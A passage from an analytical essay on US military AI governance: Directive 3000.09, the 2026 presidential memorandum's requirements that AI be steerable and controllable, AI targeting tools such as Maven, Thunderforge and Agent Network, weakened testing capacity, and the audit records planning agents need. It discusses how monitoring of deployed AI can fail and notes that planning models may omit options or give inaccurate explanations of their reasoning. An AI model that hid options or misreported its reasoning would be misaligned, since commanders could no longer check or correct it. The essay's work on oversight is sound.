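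The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such controls might have prevented Patriot's second shootdown in 2003, if Hawley's account of the "ready" order is right. The armed services must certify that operators have had training, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do.

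Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before use. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, although it would still need testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need.

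After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it requires enough testing to show that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

It is unclear how this would apply to a system that contains a language model. The Taiwan wargame showed that different instructions can make the same model more likely to recommend opening fire, but an engineer might not think of new wording as a new algorithm. I think a reworded instruction should count as a change that needs testing, at least when it alters the system's goal.

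Before approving an autonomous weapon for use, Pentagon officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to fix unintended behaviour. Fast corrections are valuable, but each one needs testing.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The 3 September deadline passed without a widely reported replacement, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. However, a new version could have attracted little notice, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

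The memorandum requires AI for national security to be steerable, meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it. Steerability should reduce execution errors, but it doesn't help if the objectives are wrong.

The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them. This does more to prevent repeated specification errors, provided someone compares the outcomes with what the commander wanted, not just with the written objective.

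Observers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025, while EPIC, a privacy group, sees the opposite in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The text supports both views, since it orders rigorous testing and also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

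### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. A program that shows an officer a list of targets isn't itself an autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts every suggestion.

If the Pentagon treated the program as part of a weapon system, the combined system would usually count as semi-autonomous. The directive's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that identify, point out and prioritize *potential* targets, so long as an operator keeps control over selecting them. The combined system would then need realistic tests and clear controls, but no senior review.

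The distinction is sensible because a plan does no harm until people act on it. But those people can prevent harm only if they have enough time and information to notice a bad plan. A planning tool's mistakes can also spread further than a single weapon's, because one wrong assumption about the commander's priorities may affect hundreds of recommendations.

The April targeting doctrine could make the distinction harder to maintain. It describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. If a planning agent could send a weapon to attack a target unless somebody stopped it, the agent and the weapon together would probably meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most offensive uses would then need the senior review. The software might differ only in its approval setting from a version that needed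 no review.

According to Just Security, it is unclear where planning agents belong in the directive's categories, and the update should settle this. Britain's broader rule, *JSP 936*, is a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, not just to weapons, so it would cover a British planning agent even if a person chose every target. Under the directive, senior officers are responsible for the use of AI, and teams are expected to manage ethical and safety risks over a system's whole life.

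A rule that covers everything from office software to missiles has to be fairly general. The American requirement to stop or ask is narrower, but an engineer can turn it into a test. A planning tool could follow a similar rule by not ranking plans until every part of its back brief is filled in.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, helps American staffs turn intelligence into targets. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven and a data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds".

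Anthropic's language model Claude has been available inside Maven, and Bloomberg reported that the military used Anthropic's AI in the Iran operations. Little is public about which parts of the work Claude did, how officers told it what they wanted, or who had tested Claude and Maven together.

How well an officer can check a recommended strike depends on which steps now take seconds. An officer could spend ten minutes checking a target that the software found in seconds, and the system would still be far faster than before. But if the seconds include the officer's approval, the officer hardly has time to read the recommendation, let alone ask whether the strike serves the commander's purpose.

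The number of targets alone didn't make careful checking impossible. Suppose the 13,000 strikes took six weeks. At ten minutes each, checking them would take

13,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 2,170 hours,

or about 52 hours a day. Seven people working eight-hour shifts could do that. Even a full hour per target would need only about 39 people. The campaign would need more to cover rejected targets, busy days and second opinions, but a large military could find them. The harder cases are targets that will move or fire within minutes.

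The public results cover volume and speed, which don't show how many strikes a fully informed commander would have wanted. The Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The school was beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Bloomberg's report doesn't attribute the strike to AI. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent errors, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This would be a good use of AI because it would check the data as well as produce recommendations.

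In its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, Anthropic insisted that its technology wasn't yet reliable enough for them and that people should make the final decision to use force. But requiring human approval doesn't address how an AI draws up the list of options, so a person can make every final decision and still choose from a list that reflects the wrong priorities.

### Thunderforge and faster mission analysis

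In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. This project uses AI agents to help staffs draft and test plans for large operations, beginning with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

Scale AI claims a 36% gain in the speed of mission analysis. This could mean that the work takes 36% less time, which would cut a ten-hour job to 6.4 hours, or that a staff does 36% more work per hour, which would cut it to about 7.4. To judge the claim, an outsider would also need to know who ran the test, how many staffs took part, what they used for comparison, and whether they had already practised on the same problem.

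Either gain would be useful to a staff with one night to plan an attack. But omissions were common in the analyses that models wrote for MA-Bench, and a tool could save several hours partly by leaving out the reason for a supporting attack. Measuring only the tool's speed would not reveal that omission.

A fairer test would have several staffs analyse the same order, some with the tool and some without. The commander who wrote the order would mark the results without knowing which staffs had used the tool. The time saved would be much more meaningful alongside those marks. Little is public about how planners enter a commander's intent into Thunderforge, who checks whether its plans fit that intent, or how often the plans fit.

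### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Stanley's office leads the program together with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. MeriTalk also reports that the program will start with decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors, says the program builds on technology from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra.

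The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. That limit keeps it outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, as long as a person makes a real choice among the options.

An agent that scans everything has to decide what is worth a commander's attention. Suppose it finds an enemy missile launcher near a border and offers three ways to destroy it, each workable and lawful. If the commander mainly wants to avoid a wider war, the best option might be to watch the launcher and move friendly troops out of range. A commander under pressure may not notice that this option is missing, because the three on the screen look like a complete set.

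The public descriptions don't explain how a commander would tell the agents about such a priority. The priority could be set in a typed instruction, a setting, a ranking formula or the software's general guidance, and each would need a different check. There are no public figures for how often commanders accepted the options or judged that the options fitted the intent.

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026), Defense One's article on the launch, also notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. The three commands could address some of these concerns by running the test suggested above for DASH, in which only the commander's priorities are changed, and publishing whether the options changed.

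### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons and, under Directive 3000.09, sets standards for testing autonomous ones. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. Critics worried that the office would have too few experts just as AI made testing harder.

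The best recent evidence about the Pentagon's AI projects comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 10 included tools that identify targets and improve tactical decisions.

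- Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.
- Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which come from a memo and aren't binding. Ten projects are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Still, specification errors are more likely to be missed when it's unclear who will monitor a system after deployment, because many appear only in use.

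The Pentagon group that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and the GAO thought the group was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

New systems are reaching troops faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons. Under the order, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates new risk. Any refusal must come with a signed explanation, and officials must count delay as a risk.

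Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense, and a base under drone attack can't wait a year for paperwork, but somebody has to notice when conditions have changed, as they had for Patriot in 2003. I would also require a signed explanation for approvals, since investigators are more likely to need one after an approval than after a refusal.

Officials argue that operations are the best test. Hegseth's Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up autonomous warfare, will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports its leaders' promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They have a point, because working directly with operators should reveal some faults that a laboratory would miss. Tests before the 2003 war had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, and the Army still sent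 it into combat without training crews to handle the problem.

But combat is a bad place to discover that a system has the wrong goal. Its results can also mislead officials if they count the wrong thing, such as targets struck, just as the British analysts first counted aircraft shot down. A system that pursues the wrong measure well would look successful and get more funding.

Testing could also become less independent. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command that would have its own budget and authority to run operational tests. The testers would then work for the command that wanted to use the system. They would probably understand the mission better than outsiders but would also have a reason to be lenient.

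Officials' other main answer is that humans make the decisions. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Hegseth was blunter about the trade-off in January, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true for a tool that sorts supply requests, but it is much less likely to be true for one that recommends targets, unless the people approving the targets can tell when the alignment is imperfect.

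### What an auditor would need

Suppose a planning agent recommends destroying a bridge, the staff approves, and the brigade then can't cross the river. An investigator would want to know whether the commander forgot to mention the crossing, the staff left it out of the agent's instructions, or the agent ignored it. The plan would look the same in all three cases, so the investigator would have to rely on the records the headquarters kept.

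| Record | What it would show | Known requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order and the goal as entered, with every revision | Whether the goal lost part of the intent | None for planning agents |
| Model and software versions | Whether an update changed the plan | For AI used to develop software, but not for plans |
| Data used, with times | Whether the agent had old or false information | Significant datasets for software development; auditable data sources for weapons |
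| Options rejected, and by whom | Whether a better plan was available | None for planning agents |
| Reason for approval | What the officer checked and believed | None for planning agents |

The entries for software come from a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. People must also review AI-written changes to any function critical to safety or security. The same practices would be useful for battle plans, but the instruction doesn't cover them. Classified or local rules may require more than the public ones.

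NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent unannounced updates in the middle of a campaign, but agencies would still need to record which version produced a particular plan.

For a language model, the record should include the full prompt, any documents the model retrieved, its randomness setting, and every answer if the staff ran it several times. Otherwise an investigator might rerun the order, get a sensible plan and mistakenly conclude that nothing went wrong. The model's explanation is also worth keeping, though it may be inaccurate.

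Storage is not a serious obstacle. If a tool produces 6,000 proposals an hour, as two did in DASH, and each is 500 words long, an hour's text takes up roughly 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The approving officer's time is scarcer in a fight, but one line per target would often be enough, such as "destroys the launcher before the convoy arrives; no civilians seen at 14:10". If the convoy had already changed its route, the investigator could see from that line which belief was out of date.
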